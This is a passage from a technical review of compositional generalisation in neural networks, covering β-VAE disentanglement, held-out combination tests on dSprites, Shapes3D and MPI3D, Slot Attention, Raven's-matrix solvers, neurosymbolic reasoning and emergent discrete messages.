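Of all the tests, this comes closest to what Fodor and Pylyshyn meant by systematicity. The network was given the parts and examples of them combined in pairs, but it couldn't combine them in a slightly longer chain. Willkomm and colleagues conclude that meta-learning, as currently practised, doesn't guarantee systematic behaviour. They tested small networks trained on a narrow family of grammars, so their conclusion may not hold for large language models. They also don't know how well people would do on these chains, so the result doesn't show that the networks fall short of human ability.

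The experiment's inputs were symbolic in both senses of the word, since every word and colour was a discrete token with its own position in the string. The networks failed anyway, because of how they processed the tokens. Willkomm and colleagues cite a similar result from a visual task, in which a meta-trained network transforms coloured grids according to rules. The network solved 87% of three-step problems when its training demonstrations included two-step combinations, and 21% when they did not.

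## Scalar codes tested on unseen combinations

The networks in Willkomm and colleagues' experiments received words and colours as ready-made symbols, but an image model has to work out the parts of an image from its pixels. The most studied method for doing this aims for a scalar-tokened representation, and its standard model is the β-VAE. Several groups have tested whether the β-VAE and its relatives can handle combinations that never occurred in training.

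### Why the β-VAE separates factors

Irina Higgins and colleagues introduced the β-VAE in 2017. Its training minimises

reconstruction error + β · Σⱼ ½(μⱼ² + σⱼ² − ln σⱼ² − 1)

where μⱼ and σⱼ² are the mean and variance that the encoder outputs for dimension j of the code. Because the decoder works from a random sample, the reconstruction error is an average over noisy versions of the code.

The sum measures how far the encoder's output distribution is from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The μⱼ² term grows as codes move away from zero, and the −ln σⱼ² term grows as the noise shrinks. A dimension with mean 0 and variance 1 for every image adds nothing to the sum and carries no information. A dimension with a mean of 1 and a σ of 0.1 adds about 2.3, which β = 8 raises to about 18. Using a dimension lowers the total loss only if it reduces the reconstruction error by more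 than this penalty.

The model is pushed to separate factors because the encoder sets the noise for each dimension independently. Suppose an object's size changes the pixels ten times as strongly as its rotation. If each factor has its own dimension, the encoder can keep size precise and leave rotation noisy, which lowers the penalty on the code. If both dimensions mix size and rotation, both need low noise, because an error in either one changes the size. When the noise is small, the penalty for each dimension is β times the logarithm of how strongly it changes the image, plus a constant. Apart from the constants, the penalty for the separated code is β(ln 10 + ln 1), or about 2.3β. An equal mixture changes the image with strength 7.1 along each dimension (the root mean square of 10 and 1), so its penalty is 2β ln 7.1, or about 3.9β.

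This preference depends on how strongly each factor changes the pixels. If two factors change the image equally strongly, the calculated penalty is the same for mixing them as for separating them.

### The impossibility result and training on pairs

Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 that no method can guarantee disentanglement from unlabelled images alone, unless it makes assumptions about the images or the model. Suppose that the images vary in two independent factors, a and b, each with a standard bell curve. Define

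u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2

Then u and v are also independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution. A decoder that receives u and v can calculate a = (u + v)/√2 and b = (u − v)/√2 and draw exactly the same images. The images therefore fit both codes equally well, even though changing a alone changes both u and v. By the general theorem, infinitely many such mixed codes exist whenever there are at least two independent factors, whatever their distributions. Choosing among them requires an assumption, such as the β-VAE's preference for certain codes, and that assumption can be wrong for a given dataset.

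Pairs of images can remove the ambiguity. If two images differ only in a, one number changes in the code (a, b) but both change in the code (u, v), so a training rule that favours changes in few numbers excludes the mixed code. Locatello and colleagues used this idea in their 2020 model, Ada-GVAE. The model encodes both images of a pair, finds the dimensions in which the two codes differ least, and replaces both values in those dimensions with their average before decoding. Only the remaining dimensions can encode the difference between the images. The researchers control which factors differ in each pair, but the model receives no label for the factor that changed.

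The theory behind such methods guarantees the correct code only for images from the training distribution, and only with unlimited data. Experiments are needed to determine whether the code remains correct on new combinations.

### Three kinds of gap in the training data

Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, trained autoencoders on dSprites and Shapes3D with three kinds of gaps and tested whether they could reconstruct the missing images.

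| Condition | Missing from dSprites | Missing from Shapes3D |
|---|---|---|
| Recombination to element | Ellipses in the bottom right corner, within one range of sizes and one range of rotations | Cylinders of one size from one angle, with floor, wall and object colours all from the upper half of the colour range |
| Recombination to range | All squares in the right half of the image | All oblong objects in colours from the upper half of the range |
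| Extrapolation | Everything in the right half of the image | All floors in colours from the upper half of the range |

In the recombination-to-element condition, training still included ellipses in that corner at other rotations. It left out one of the 243 blocks into which Montero and colleagues divided the dataset. In the recombination-to-range condition, training left out every example of one pairing, which removed about a sixth of dSprites and an eighth of Shapes3D. The extrapolation condition doesn't test compositional generalisation, because the missing values never occurred in training.

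Montero and colleagues trained an ordinary VAE, β-VAEs with β set to 8 and 12, and FactorVAEs with three penalty strengths. They trained each model three times and reported the most disentangled run. As a control, they also trained a decoder without an encoder, giving it the true factor values as input, to test what a decoder can do with a perfectly disentangled code.

All of the models could draw the missing ellipses, but none could reliably draw the missing squares or oblongs. Disentanglement made no difference to success, but it did affect the type of error. When asked for a square on the right, models with entangled codes tended to draw a blob in the correct place, while models with more disentangled codes drew the most similar shape that had occurred there in training. The decoder given the true factors had a lower error than the autoencoders on the missing images, but it also failed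 to draw the missing combination. On Shapes3D a few reconstructions were correct, mostly those of cyan oblongs, whose colour is close to that of the green oblongs in training.

Reconstruction might not require a model to use its factors separately, so Montero and colleagues designed a task that does. The model receives two images and an instruction such as "shape", and has to draw the first image with the shape of the second. The model learned the task and developed strongly disentangled codes even with β = 1. The errors below are negative log-likelihoods, so lower is better.

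| Condition | Disentanglement score | Error in training | Error on missing combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombination to element | 0.96 | 36.6 | 13.7 |
| Recombination to range | 0.71 | 50.1 | 346.1 |
| Extrapolation | 0.82 | 31.7 | 19,138.8 |

Montero and colleagues concluded that the models generalise by similarity to training images. A large ellipse at a new rotation closely resembles many training images, whereas for a square on the right, the training set has only squares in other positions and other shapes on the right.

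### Errors in the encoder and the decoder

When an autoencoder fails on a square on the right, the encoder may have given it the wrong code, or the decoder may have drawn the wrong image from the right code. Montero, Bowers and colleagues examined the codes directly in *Lost in Latent Space* (2022). They used the task with two images to obtain codes that were almost perfectly disentangled on the training combinations, then plotted the codes of the combinations left out of training.

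The encoder had put the unseen combinations in the wrong place. On dSprites and Shapes3D, their codes were so far off that they overlapped with those of combinations from training. The same happened when Montero and colleagues removed the decoder and trained the encoder to output the true factor values, and when they trained a full model on all the images, froze its decoder, and trained a new encoder without those combinations. The encoder therefore fails even with perfect targets, and the 2021 control had already shown that giving the decoder perfect inputs does not prevent it from failing.

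The models did succeed on some large gaps. On Shapes3D, Montero and colleagues removed every image that combined a warm floor colour with a cold wall colour, and the models reconstructed them well. On MPI3D they succeeded with new pairings of object shape and background colour. In both cases the two factors control different pixels, so a model can learn each one separately. Shape and position, by contrast, jointly determine the same pixels, and a pixel that is white for a square may be black for an ellipse in the same place. One autoencoder's error on Shapes3D rose from 5.9 in training to 214 on missing pairings of object shape and object colour, but only from 5.1 to 6.4 on missing pairings of floor and wall colour. Its codes were almost perfectly disentangled in both experiments.

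Sharing pixels doesn't always lead to failure. The Spatial Broadcast Decoder, which receives each pixel's coordinates along with the code, had earlier succeeded on images of a single circle at positions missing from training, and Montero and colleagues replicated this. But the model failed when each image showed either a triangle or a square and one of those shapes never appeared in the middle of the image during training.

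### Wider tests of encoders

For *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, Lukas Schott and colleagues trained more than 2,000 models of 17 types to test how well they could recover the factors of an image. Some models learned a code without labels, from which a readout then predicted the factors, while others were trained with labels to predict the factors directly. The score in the table is R² times 100, where 100 is a perfect prediction and 0 is roughly the score for always guessing the average. Rotations in the dSprites images cover only a quarter turn, because a square looks the same after each quarter turn.

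| Model | dSprites, random split | dSprites, new combinations | Shapes3D, new combinations | MPI3D, random split | MPI3D, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE, no labels | 94.3 | 4.3 | 99.6 | 79.4 | −6.2 |
| Ada-GVAE, image pairs | 99.8 | 9.3 | 99.4 | 64.5 | −3.3 |
| SlowVAE, image pairs | 99.8 | 58.9 | 97.2 | 89.0 | −16.6 |
| Convolutional network, labels | 100.0 | 53.3 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 34.7 |
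| CoordConv, labels | 100.0 | 99.1 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 27.7 |
| DenseNet, labels | 100.0 | 97.6 | 99.3 | 100.0 | 44.0 |

Ada-GVAE, which trains on pairs of images to get around the impossibility result, did about as badly as the β-VAE on new combinations in dSprites and MPI3D. The readout didn't cause the failure, since it scored at least 99.6 on every split when Schott and colleagues gave it the true factor values. In that control, it only had to copy its input or reverse the sign.

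Schott and colleagues' near-perfect results on Shapes3D seem to contradict Montero and colleagues' findings, but the two groups removed different images from training. Schott and colleagues trained on every Shapes3D image in which at least one of floor colour, wall colour, object colour and viewing angle had the first value on its list, and tested on the rest. Every object shape therefore occurred in training with every object colour, the pairing on which Montero and colleagues' models failed. The factors recombined in the test were mostly colours of separate surfaces, each usually in the same part of the image. On MPI3D, by contrast, the split used only the two rotations of the robotic arm, so 72% of the pairs of rotations never occurred in training.

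CoordConv is a convolutional network that receives pixel coordinates, as the Spatial Broadcast Decoder does. It scored 99.1 on dSprites, against 53.3 for the ordinary network, which suggests that the coordinates help with new positions and rotations. They didn't help on MPI3D, where the arm moves in three dimensions and can hide parts of the object.

Mahon and colleagues left a smaller gap in the training data. They chose one shape and one size, removed all images that had both, trained an autoencoder on the rest and fitted a readout to its codes. They rescaled accuracy so that 0 is chance level. The β-VAE's results, in per cent, were as follows.

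| Dataset | Shape, new combination | Shape, random test images | Size, new combination | Size, random test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 0 | 82 | 62 | 66 |
| Shapes3D | 33 | 96 | 68 | 97 |
| MPI3D | 89 | 91 | 4 | 77 |

On dSprites and MPI3D, the readout identified one factor of the new pair correctly about as often as usual but almost always missed the other, much as the decoders drew the wrong shape in the right place. Across the seven set-ups that Mahon and colleagues tested, the best accuracy on shape and size together was 30% on Shapes3D, 2.3% on MPI3D and 0.9% on dSprites. MTD, a model they trained with full labels that reserves a block of numbers for each factor, scored 0 on all three.

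The readout may be part of the problem, because it could learn from the training images that a certain shape never has a certain size. Mahon and colleagues tried a linear readout, which they thought couldn't learn such a rule, but it usually did worse. This isn't conclusive, because a linear readout could learn part of the rule if the missing size is the smallest or the largest.

Mahon and colleagues also dispute the finding that disentanglement makes no difference, because in their study disentanglement scores correlated with accuracy on new combinations. The correlation was 0.46 for the DCI disentanglement score. But nearly all the models were close to chance on dSprites and MPI3D, so most of the evidence comes from Shapes3D. Schott and colleagues report a correlation of 0.63 between disentanglement and readout performance, though it varied between datasets and splits. Both groups measured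 how well a readout could predict the factors, whereas Montero and colleagues' 2021 paper measured how well decoders drew the images. Disentanglement may well help a little with predicting factors but not with drawing images.

### Models that represent whole objects

Montero, Bowers and Malhotra (2024), in *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation*, tested Slot Attention on the cases that had failed earlier. Slot Attention divides an image into patches, and a fixed number of vectors, called slots, compete to represent them. A decoder draws each slot's contribution and combines the results. Ideally each object gets its own slot, but no single number in a slot encodes only colour or only shape.

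Slot Attention could reconstruct oblongs in colours they never had in training. Its error on these images was 9.8, against 180 for an ordinary autoencoder, and reconstructions with an error below 20 usually look identical to the original. It did less well on dSprites when half of the heart's rotations were missing from training. The reconstructions had roughly the right shape at the right angle, but the details were wrong. Their average pixel error was 3.1, and dSprites reconstructions usually look correct when the error is below 10, so pixel error alone would not have revealed the failure.

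Montero and colleagues suspected that the dip in the heart was the problem, because at a new rotation it forms a pattern of pixels that no training image contains. To test this, they made a dataset from the twelve pentominoes, shapes made of five equal squares, with only straight edges and right angles. They removed half of the rotations for four of the shapes and trained a simplified version of Slot Attention with a single slot. The model drew the missing rotations well, with an error of 2.2 against 10.6 for an ordinary autoencoder. It could also draw shapes that were missing from training entirely, with an error of 2.5 when one shape was missing, 2.6 with three and 6.4 with six.

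Its code didn't contain an equally general representation of shape. A classifier that identified the shape from the code was right 97.7% of the time on images with familiar combinations, but only 49.9% on the new rotations. The model seems to have learned to reassemble edges and corners, which is enough to draw a shape but not to identify it. These results come from one training run per test.

### Mixing after a clean input

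The 2021 control did not explain why a decoder fails even when its input is perfectly disentangled. Liang and colleagues studied this with their images of a single bright spot. The training images covered every horizontal and every vertical position, but none had a spot in a central square. When asked for a spot there, the networks usually drew several at once. They had effectively memorised the training images and superimposed those with the requested horizontal position on those with the requested vertical position.

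Liang and colleagues found that the two coordinates mixed gradually more from layer to layer, and that the distortion was strongest in the missing region. The input format made little difference, as networks failed whether each coordinate was a single number or a row of numbers with a bump at the right position. Liang and colleagues report the same failure for one-hot inputs but don't show those results.

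Both remedies rely on the fact that a round spot with soft edges is the product of a vertical stripe and a horizontal stripe, so a network that can draw the stripes and multiply them can put a spot anywhere. The first gives the network a separate image-sized grid of weights for each value of each coordinate, and adds a penalty that keeps these grids simple. With the penalty, the grids developed stripes and the network could draw spots in the missing region.

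The other remedy adds images of single stripes to the training data. With spots alone, the number of training images needed for 90% accuracy grew roughly with the cube of the image width N. With 2N stripes added, about 7N spots were enough. A network trained only on stripes drew a cross in the missing region, so the training data still had to include some spots for the network to learn to keep only the intersection.

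Liang and colleagues used images much simpler than photographs, and they don't claim that their remedies will work everywhere. Camposampiero and colleagues provide some support on harder images, as they got better results on MPI3D with separate subnetworks, which keep the factors apart for longer.

### Scalar layout and discrete values

These experiments show that giving each factor its own number is not enough for compositional generalisation. The strongest evidence is that the decoder given the true factors still couldn't draw a square on the right. This rules out the explanation that the β-VAE and FactorVAE failed only because they separated the factors imperfectly.

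Giving each factor a separate place in the code may still be useful despite these results. Most of the experiments test more than the code itself, because the encoder has to produce it from an unfamiliar image or the decoder has to draw an unfamiliar image from it. A correct disentangled code may still be easier to use in later tasks, such as visual puzzles. Scalars may also be a poor way to implement this layout, since Yang and colleagues got much better results on a random split by giving each factor a vector.

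These results are weaker evidence on whether the values should be discrete, because most of the models had continuous codes. Rounding could correct some encoder errors. Suppose a code represents a square as 0, an ellipse as 1 and a heart as 2. If the encoder outputs 0.3 for a square in a new position, rounding gives the correct value, but if it outputs 0.8, rounding turns the square into an ellipse. In the 2022 experiments on dSprites and Shapes3D, the codes had moved far enough to overlap with those of other combinations, so rounding might often have picked the wrong value. On MPI3D the shifts were smaller, so rounding might have helped more.

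Rounding can't help a decoder that already receives exact values. The decoder in the 2021 control received the true factors of dSprites, which take their values from short lists. Its input therefore had a separate place for each factor and a finite set of values. The input lacked only a learned codebook, and the decoder treated the values as ordinary numbers.

In the 2022 follow-up, Montero and colleagues considered whether shape causes trouble because it is a discrete factor in a continuous code. They tested CascadeVAE, which learns discrete and continuous code values together, on dSprites with the squares on the right missing. It also failed to put the familiar shape in the new position. This was one model on one dataset, and CascadeVAE also differs from the β-VAE in its training method, so the result can't isolate the effect of discreteness.

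## Disentangled codes in abstract visual reasoning puzzles

Even if disentangled codes don't help a model draw or recognise unfamiliar images, they might help a second model reason about images. The usual test of this idea is based on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a human intelligence test from 1938. The test-taker sees a 3 × 3 grid of pictures with the bottom-right one missing, works out the rules that the rows follow, and picks the missing picture from a set of answers. This means comparing pictures one property at a time, which should be easier when the code represents each property separately. In 2019 van Steenkiste and colleagues ran the first large study of whether disentangled codes help with these puzzles.

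### How the puzzles work

The study used pictures from dSprites and 3dshapes (also called Shapes3D). For the dSprites puzzles, van Steenkiste and colleagues dropped rotation, because some shapes look the same at several angles, and added five background greys and six object colours. They also used fewer sizes and positions so that people could tell them apart. In the 3dshapes puzzles, size and viewing angle have four values each.

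Every rule has the same form, which is that some factor stays constant along each row. A program builds each puzzle in five steps.

1. It decides at random whether one, two or three factors will follow the rule, and which ones.
2. It picks a value of each of these factors for each row. Different rows can have different values.
3. It fills in the remaining factors at random, and draws again if one of them happens to be constant along both of the first two rows.
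4. It makes five wrong answers. Each starts as a copy of the right answer, and the program then redraws the free factors and changes one of the constant factors so that the picture breaks a rule.
5. It puts the right answer at a random position among the six, so guessing succeeds one time in six.

In one of the published 3dshapes puzzles, the background colour, the viewing angle and the object's shape are constant along each of the first two rows. The two pictures in the last row both show a cylinder from the same angle against a light blue background. The right answer must have these three properties, and only one of the six answer choices does. Its floor colour, object colour and size don't matter.

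The last row alone isn't enough to solve the puzzle, because its two pictures may match on a free factor by accident. With ten floor colours, ten object colours and four sizes, this happens about 39% of the time. *DAReN* (Sahu, Basioti and Pavlovic, 2021) calls these accidental matches distractors. The solver needs the first two rows to tell which matches are rules.

### The Wild Relation Network

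Van Steenkiste and colleagues solved the puzzles with an existing model, the Wild Relation Network, or WReN. For each possible answer a, it computes

score(a) = f( Σ g(e₁, e₂) )

where the sum runs over all pairs of codes from nine pictures, the eight in the grid and the answer a. The small network g takes two codes and outputs a vector that can indicate, for example, whether the two pictures show the same shape. The model adds up these vectors, and a second network, f, turns the total into a score. The answer with the highest score wins. Because the same g handles every pair, it is hard for the model to succeed by memorising individual pictures.

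If a single number in the code represents shape, g can check whether two pictures show the same shape by comparing that number in each. If shape is spread over several numbers that also depend on colour and size, g must first learn to extract it.

### What disentanglement contributed

Van Steenkiste and colleagues trained 360 encoders with four unsupervised methods, β-VAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE and DIP-VAE. Two of the methods had two versions, and each of the six versions was trained with six settings and five random starts on two datasets. They then trained ten WReNs on the codes from each encoder, or 3,600 in all, for 100,000 steps each with 32 new puzzles per step.

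On average, the WReNs with pretrained codes reached about 80% accuracy on dSprites and 90% on 3dshapes. WReNs trained from pixels did worse, and some never did better than chance. WReNs that received the true factor values did well after only a few training steps.

During the first 20,000 training steps, accuracy on the puzzles correlated strongly with the encoder's FactorVAE score and slightly less strongly with its DCI score. By 100,000 steps the strong correlation had disappeared, and accuracy depended more on how well the autoencoder reconstructed the images, which reflects how much information the code contains. The most disentangled quarter of the encoders stayed ahead throughout training, but their advantage shrank.

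Disentanglement therefore improved the WReNs' sample efficiency, meaning they learned from fewer examples. Even so, 20,000 steps correspond to 640,000 puzzles.

The study doesn't show that disentanglement helps with new combinations, because the test contained none. The encoders trained on pictures from the whole dataset, and the same program generated the training and test puzzles. The 3dshapes puzzles use at most 64,000 different pictures. Each puzzle has 14 pictures, and after 1,000 steps a WReN had already received 448,000, about seven times that number. The test puzzles were mostly new arrangements of familiar pictures, so they don't meet Camposampiero and colleagues' definition of compositional generalisation. The rules were familiar too, because every factor had followed the constant-row rule in training.

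Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, repeated the experiment on Shapes3D with Ada-GVAE, their model that learns from pairs of images. They compared puzzle accuracy with Ada-GVAE's error in reconstructing both images of a pair from partly averaged codes. The WReN solved puzzles more accurately with low-error encoders, but again only while it had seen few examples. A low error can reflect good separation of the factors, or just a code that contains more information.

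The same paper describes a test that comes closer to measuring generalisation to new combinations. Locatello and colleagues trained a classifier to predict one factor, such as shape, from Ada-GVAE's codes for images in which another factor never varied, for example images of only red objects. They then tested it on images without red objects. The classifier tended to do better when the code was more disentangled. But the encoder had trained on all the colours, so the test showed only that the classifier could ignore a factor irrelevant to its task.

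Sahu and colleagues trained the encoder and the puzzle solver together in a model called DAReN. It finds the code dimensions that vary least along each row and averages them, much as Ada-GVAE does for pairs of images. The puzzles thus provide a signal about which factors are separate. DAReN scored higher than earlier models on both the puzzles and disentanglement, but it is designed only for constant-row rules.

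### Information or separation

Encoders that separate the factors well may also keep more information about them, which could instead explain the correlation in the 2019 study. Nai, Wen and colleagues tested this with the same kind of puzzles in *Revisiting Disentanglement in Downstream Tasks* (2024). They trained 360 disentangling autoencoders and 360 encoders with BYOL, a method that trains a network to produce similar codes for two altered versions of the same image. BYOL does not push the factors into separate numbers. They then trained five WReNs and five Transformers on each encoder's codes, 7,200 solvers in total.

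The best BYOL codes did slightly better than the best disentangled ones. Puzzle accuracy depended more on what Nai and colleagues call informativeness, measured by how well a linear model can predict the factors from the code. Among encoders with similar informativeness, disentanglement added little. Nai and colleagues also report that the 2019 study underestimated how well linear models could predict the factors, which made informativeness look less important than it was.

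This fits the fact that the first layer of g can learn a linear map that converts between concatenated and superposed codes. A code from which a linear model can recover the factors is therefore nearly as useful to g as one with a separate slot for each factor. Sun and colleagues later also tested Soft TPR on these puzzles.

### Solvers that work with symbols

Another line of research gives the solver explicit symbols. Much of it uses RAVEN, a dataset of matrix puzzles, each with eight possible answers. The objects in the puzzles vary in shape, size, colour, number and position. Along a row, a value can stay constant, follow a progression, such as sizes 1, 2, 3, or follow an arithmetic rule, where the third value is the sum or difference of the first two. A fourth rule, "distribute three", puts the same three values in every row in a different order.

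RAVEN's original answer sets had a flaw that let a network come close to the best scores of the time from the answers alone, without the grid, according to earlier work cited in *Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (Say Eren, Ezquerro and Özdenizci, 2026). A revised dataset, I-RAVEN, has fairer answer sets. The wrong answers in the 2019 puzzles are altered copies of the right one, which could allow the same shortcut, but WReN can't use it because it scores each answer separately.

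*Neuro-vector* systems combine a network that recognises attributes with a solver that calculates with long vectors. In *A Neuro-vector-symbolic Architecture for Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices* (2022), the network outputs a probability for each attribute value, and the solver turns these probabilities into vectors and applies hand-written rules to them. *Probabilistic Abduction for Visual Abstract Reasoning via Learning Rules in Vector-symbolic Architectures* (Hersche, di Stefano and colleagues, 2024) reports that this system scores 88.1% on I-RAVEN, compared with 84.3% for SCL, a neural network without a symbolic solver.

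Hersche and colleagues' own solver, Learn-VRF, learns the rules from examples. It encodes each attribute value as a vector of 1,024 zeros and ones, chosen so that binding the vectors for 2 and 3 gives the vector for 5. Binding thus adds values and unbinding subtracts them, while the vectors stay the same length. Every rule has the form

missing value = (c₁ + c₂ + c₃) − (c₄ + c₅ + c₆)

where each c is either the value in one of the other panels or zero, and training determines which. For "distribute three", the solver can add up the first row and subtract the two known values in the last. If the first row is 1, 4, 6 and the last row starts with 4, 6, the missing value is 11 − 10 = 1. To decide which rule applies to a puzzle, Learn-VRF checks how well each one predicts the last panels of the first two rows.

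To test Learn-VRF on new combinations, Hersche and colleagues removed from training every puzzle in which a particular rule governed a particular attribute, such as the constant rule for shape, and then tested the solver only on those puzzles. They did this for 11 pairs of rules and attributes. Learn-VRF got at least 98.8% right on every pair. An ordinary neural network scored between 14.8% and 75.0%, although it had reached 97.6% when all the pairs occurred in training. Guessing would give 12.5%. GPT-3, an older language model, scored between 65.8% and 94.7%, but it may have encountered such puzzles in its training data.

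The comparison doesn't show that symbols were the reason for the success, because both solvers received symbolic attribute values directly from the dataset's labels. Neither had to recognise anything in an image. The ordinary network had a separate subnetwork for each attribute, so a progression learned for colour could not carry over to shape. Learn-VRF applies one set of rules to all attributes, and the form of its rules already suits arithmetic. But sums and differences cannot express the logical operations that some rules use to combine positions in grids with several objects. Learn-VRF can solve at most 76.1% of puzzles with a 2 × 2 grid of positions, and it solved 73.5% in a test without held-out pairs.

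Say Eren and colleagues provide a closer comparison of discrete and continuous values. Their system, SLOT-DWN, starts from the vectors that Slot Attention learns for each object. It turns each number in these vectors into a row of bits, each recording whether the number exceeds a particular threshold. With thresholds of −1, 0 and 1, the number 0.4 becomes 1, 1, 0. The same lookup tables then compare every pair of objects bit by bit. The earlier system OCRA uses the same Slot Attention model but reasons about continuous vectors with a Transformer.

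In the next test, the systems trained on only five of 100 objects and had to apply the learned relations to the other 95. Scores are percentage accuracies averaged over ten runs.

| Task | SLOT-DWN (bits) | OCRA (continuous) | ResNet-50 (no separate objects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are two objects the same? | 98.6 | 88.0 | 66.6 |
| Find a pair with the same relation | 88.5 | 85.3 | 49.9 |
| Complete a set of three objects | 84.4 | 86.4 | 50.1 |
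| Complete a pattern such as ABA | 91.5 | 92.8 | 54.8 |

The solver with binary codes did clearly better on the first task, where the answer is yes or no. On the other three tasks, the two solvers scored within about three points of each other, and the continuous one scored higher on two. The solvers also differ in architecture, so the lead on the first task may not be due to the binary codes. Both did far better than ResNet-50, which doesn't represent objects separately. The test uses unfamiliar objects, so it doesn't show how well either solver handles new combinations of familiar factor values.

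### Recognising symbols and reasoning with them

In many of these systems, a network first maps pixels to symbols, a step called symbol grounding. Researchers have often assumed that compositional reasoning follows once grounding works. *Grounding vs. Compositionality* (Shahid and Rothe, 2026) tested this assumption on images of number puzzles such as Sudoku.

They compared two models built on Logic Tensor Networks, which express logical rules as functions that a neural network can train on. The first model goes from the image to the full solution in one pass. The second, iLTN, keeps a table with a probability for every digit in every cell. At each step it adjusts the table to fit the rules better and then moves it towards definite digits. Training compares the table with the correct solution after every step. Both models recognised the digits in their training puzzles with about 95% accuracy.

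Shahid and Rothe then tested three kinds of new puzzle.

| Test | One-pass model | iLTN |
|---|---|---|
| Clues with digits 5–9, after training on clues with 0–4 | 4 of 50 solved | 31 of 50 solved |
| KenKen, which adds arithmetic rules, after training on Sudoku | 22% | 52% |
| Hard puzzles that need long chains of deduction, after training on easier ones | 4% | 36% |

They give overall accuracies of 11.3% and 51.2%, although iLTN's three results average 50%. They conclude that symbol grounding is necessary but not sufficient for compositional reasoning.

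The evidence that it isn't sufficient is fairly good, since the one-pass model recognised the training digits equally well but did much worse on the new puzzles. However, the one-pass model was also trained to produce complete solutions, so the comparison is mainly between reasoning in one pass and reasoning in steps. The first test is harder to interpret, because neither model could name the new digits. Shahid and Rothe say iLTN succeeded because its codes for different digits were far apart, which let it apply the rule that digits in a row must differ. A grid could apparently count as solved if it followed the rules, even with the wrong labels.

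The evidence that grounding is necessary is weaker. A version of iLTN that received the correct symbols instead of images solved on average eight fewer puzzles out of 50 than the full model. Shahid and Rothe suggest that practice with uncertain input made the full model's reasoning more robust. If so, the result shows a benefit of training on images, since the other version already had the symbols that grounding is meant to supply.

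A system can also solve its training tasks with the wrong symbols. In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that sees three images of digits and is trained only on the rule that the first two add up to the third. It can satisfy this rule by reading every image as 0. They consider it a hypothesis that explicit rules and reusable parts improve generalisation, and think it still needs testing, though they cite encouraging results on tasks such as adding longer numbers.

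### Puzzles that arrive as symbols

Researchers often give language models visual puzzles as text. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) describes a well-known version of Raven's matrices in which researchers replaced each picture with text listing its type, size and colour. GPT-3 received the RAVEN puzzles in a similar form. Success on these text versions is evidence about reasoning, but it can't show whether a model has learned a good code for images.

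The same question arises for ARC-AGI, a series of benchmarks built on grids of coloured cells. The third, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games without instructions. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmarks, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on these games with the standard test set-up and 99.9% with one that preserves the model's reasoning between requests.

The grids probably reach the models as numbers. ARC Prize reproduces notes that GPT-6 Astra wrote during the games, which refer to colours by number and to cells by coordinates. Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, reports that its agent completed every ARC-AGI-3 level without screenshots. Neither source states the input format. If the grids do arrive as numbers, each cell already has its own place and a value from a short list, so the input is symbolic in both senses before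 the model starts work. The scores would then show how well a model can find and combine rules, but not how it would encode the parts of a photograph.

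## Scalars, vectors and discrete messages compared on the same test

The encoders in the puzzle studies never had to encode a new combination of factor values. Two other studies tested codes on new combinations using the same procedure. Together they cover three formats: one number per factor, one vector per factor, and a short message of discrete symbols.

Zhenlin Xu, Marc Niethammer and Colin Raffel designed the procedure for *Compositional Generalization in Unsupervised Compositional Representation Learning* (2022). Yang and colleagues used it a year later to compare scalars and vectors.

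### A random tenth for training

Xu and colleagues train the encoder without labels on a random tenth of the images. They then freeze it, fit a readout on a few labelled training images, usually 500, and test the readout on the other nine-tenths, which contain only new combinations.

The readout is linear. For some factors it predicts a number, scored by R², and for others it chooses among the possible values, scored by accuracy. Xu and colleagues kept it simple because a powerful readout trained on many labels could do well even on raw pixels, so its score would be weak evidence about the code.

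A linear readout might underrate a code that stores the factors correctly but nonlinearly. Xu and colleagues checked this by replacing the code with the true factor values, and the readout predicted everything perfectly. With the squares of those values, it still reached 94.7% accuracy and an R² of 1.

As on Shapes3D, a random split of MPI3D leaves only small gaps in the training data, since any pair of arm rotations appears together in about 65 training images. A high score on this split therefore doesn't contradict the failures of scalar models on held-out combinations.

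### Messages between a speaker and a listener

The discrete format comes from research on emergent language, in which neural networks develop their own code while cooperating on a task. In Xu and colleagues' version, two networks cooperate to reconstruct an image, so together they form an autoencoder in which the encoder passes a discrete message to the decoder.

The speaker processes the image with a convolutional network and passes the result to an LSTM. At each step the LSTM assigns a probability to every symbol in a vocabulary of, for example, 256, and the model samples one. One symbol in the vocabulary marks the end of the message, and the standard limit is ten symbols per message. The listener processes the message with its own LSTM, whose final output is a vector of real numbers, and a convolutional decoder reconstructs the image from that vector.

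Sampling a symbol blocks the gradient, just as rounding to a codebook entry does. Xu and colleagues use Gumbel-softmax sampling, which adds a separate random number from the Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each symbol's probability and picks the symbol with the largest total. Suppose the vocabulary has three symbols with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, whose logarithms are −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30. If the random numbers are 0.2, 1.5 and 0.3, the totals are −0.31, 0.30 and −2.00, so the second symbol is picked. Over many draws, each symbol is picked in proportion to its original probability.

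The method also applies the softmax function to the totals, which turns them into shares that add up to 1, here 0.33, 0.61 and 0.06. The listener receives the definite choice (0, 1, 0), but training computes the gradient as if the listener had received the shares. The shares change smoothly with the speaker's probabilities, so the speaker can learn.

These messages are symbolic only in that every value comes from a finite list. No position is reserved for colour or shape. MPI3D's factors have 100 values in total, so seven symbols from a vocabulary of 100 could name the seven factor values in a fixed order. The networks didn't learn this code. They generalised better with longer messages or larger vocabularies, yet ten symbols from a vocabulary of 256 already carry 80 bits, and 20 bits are enough to number every image in MPI3D.

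### More pressure to disentangle, worse results

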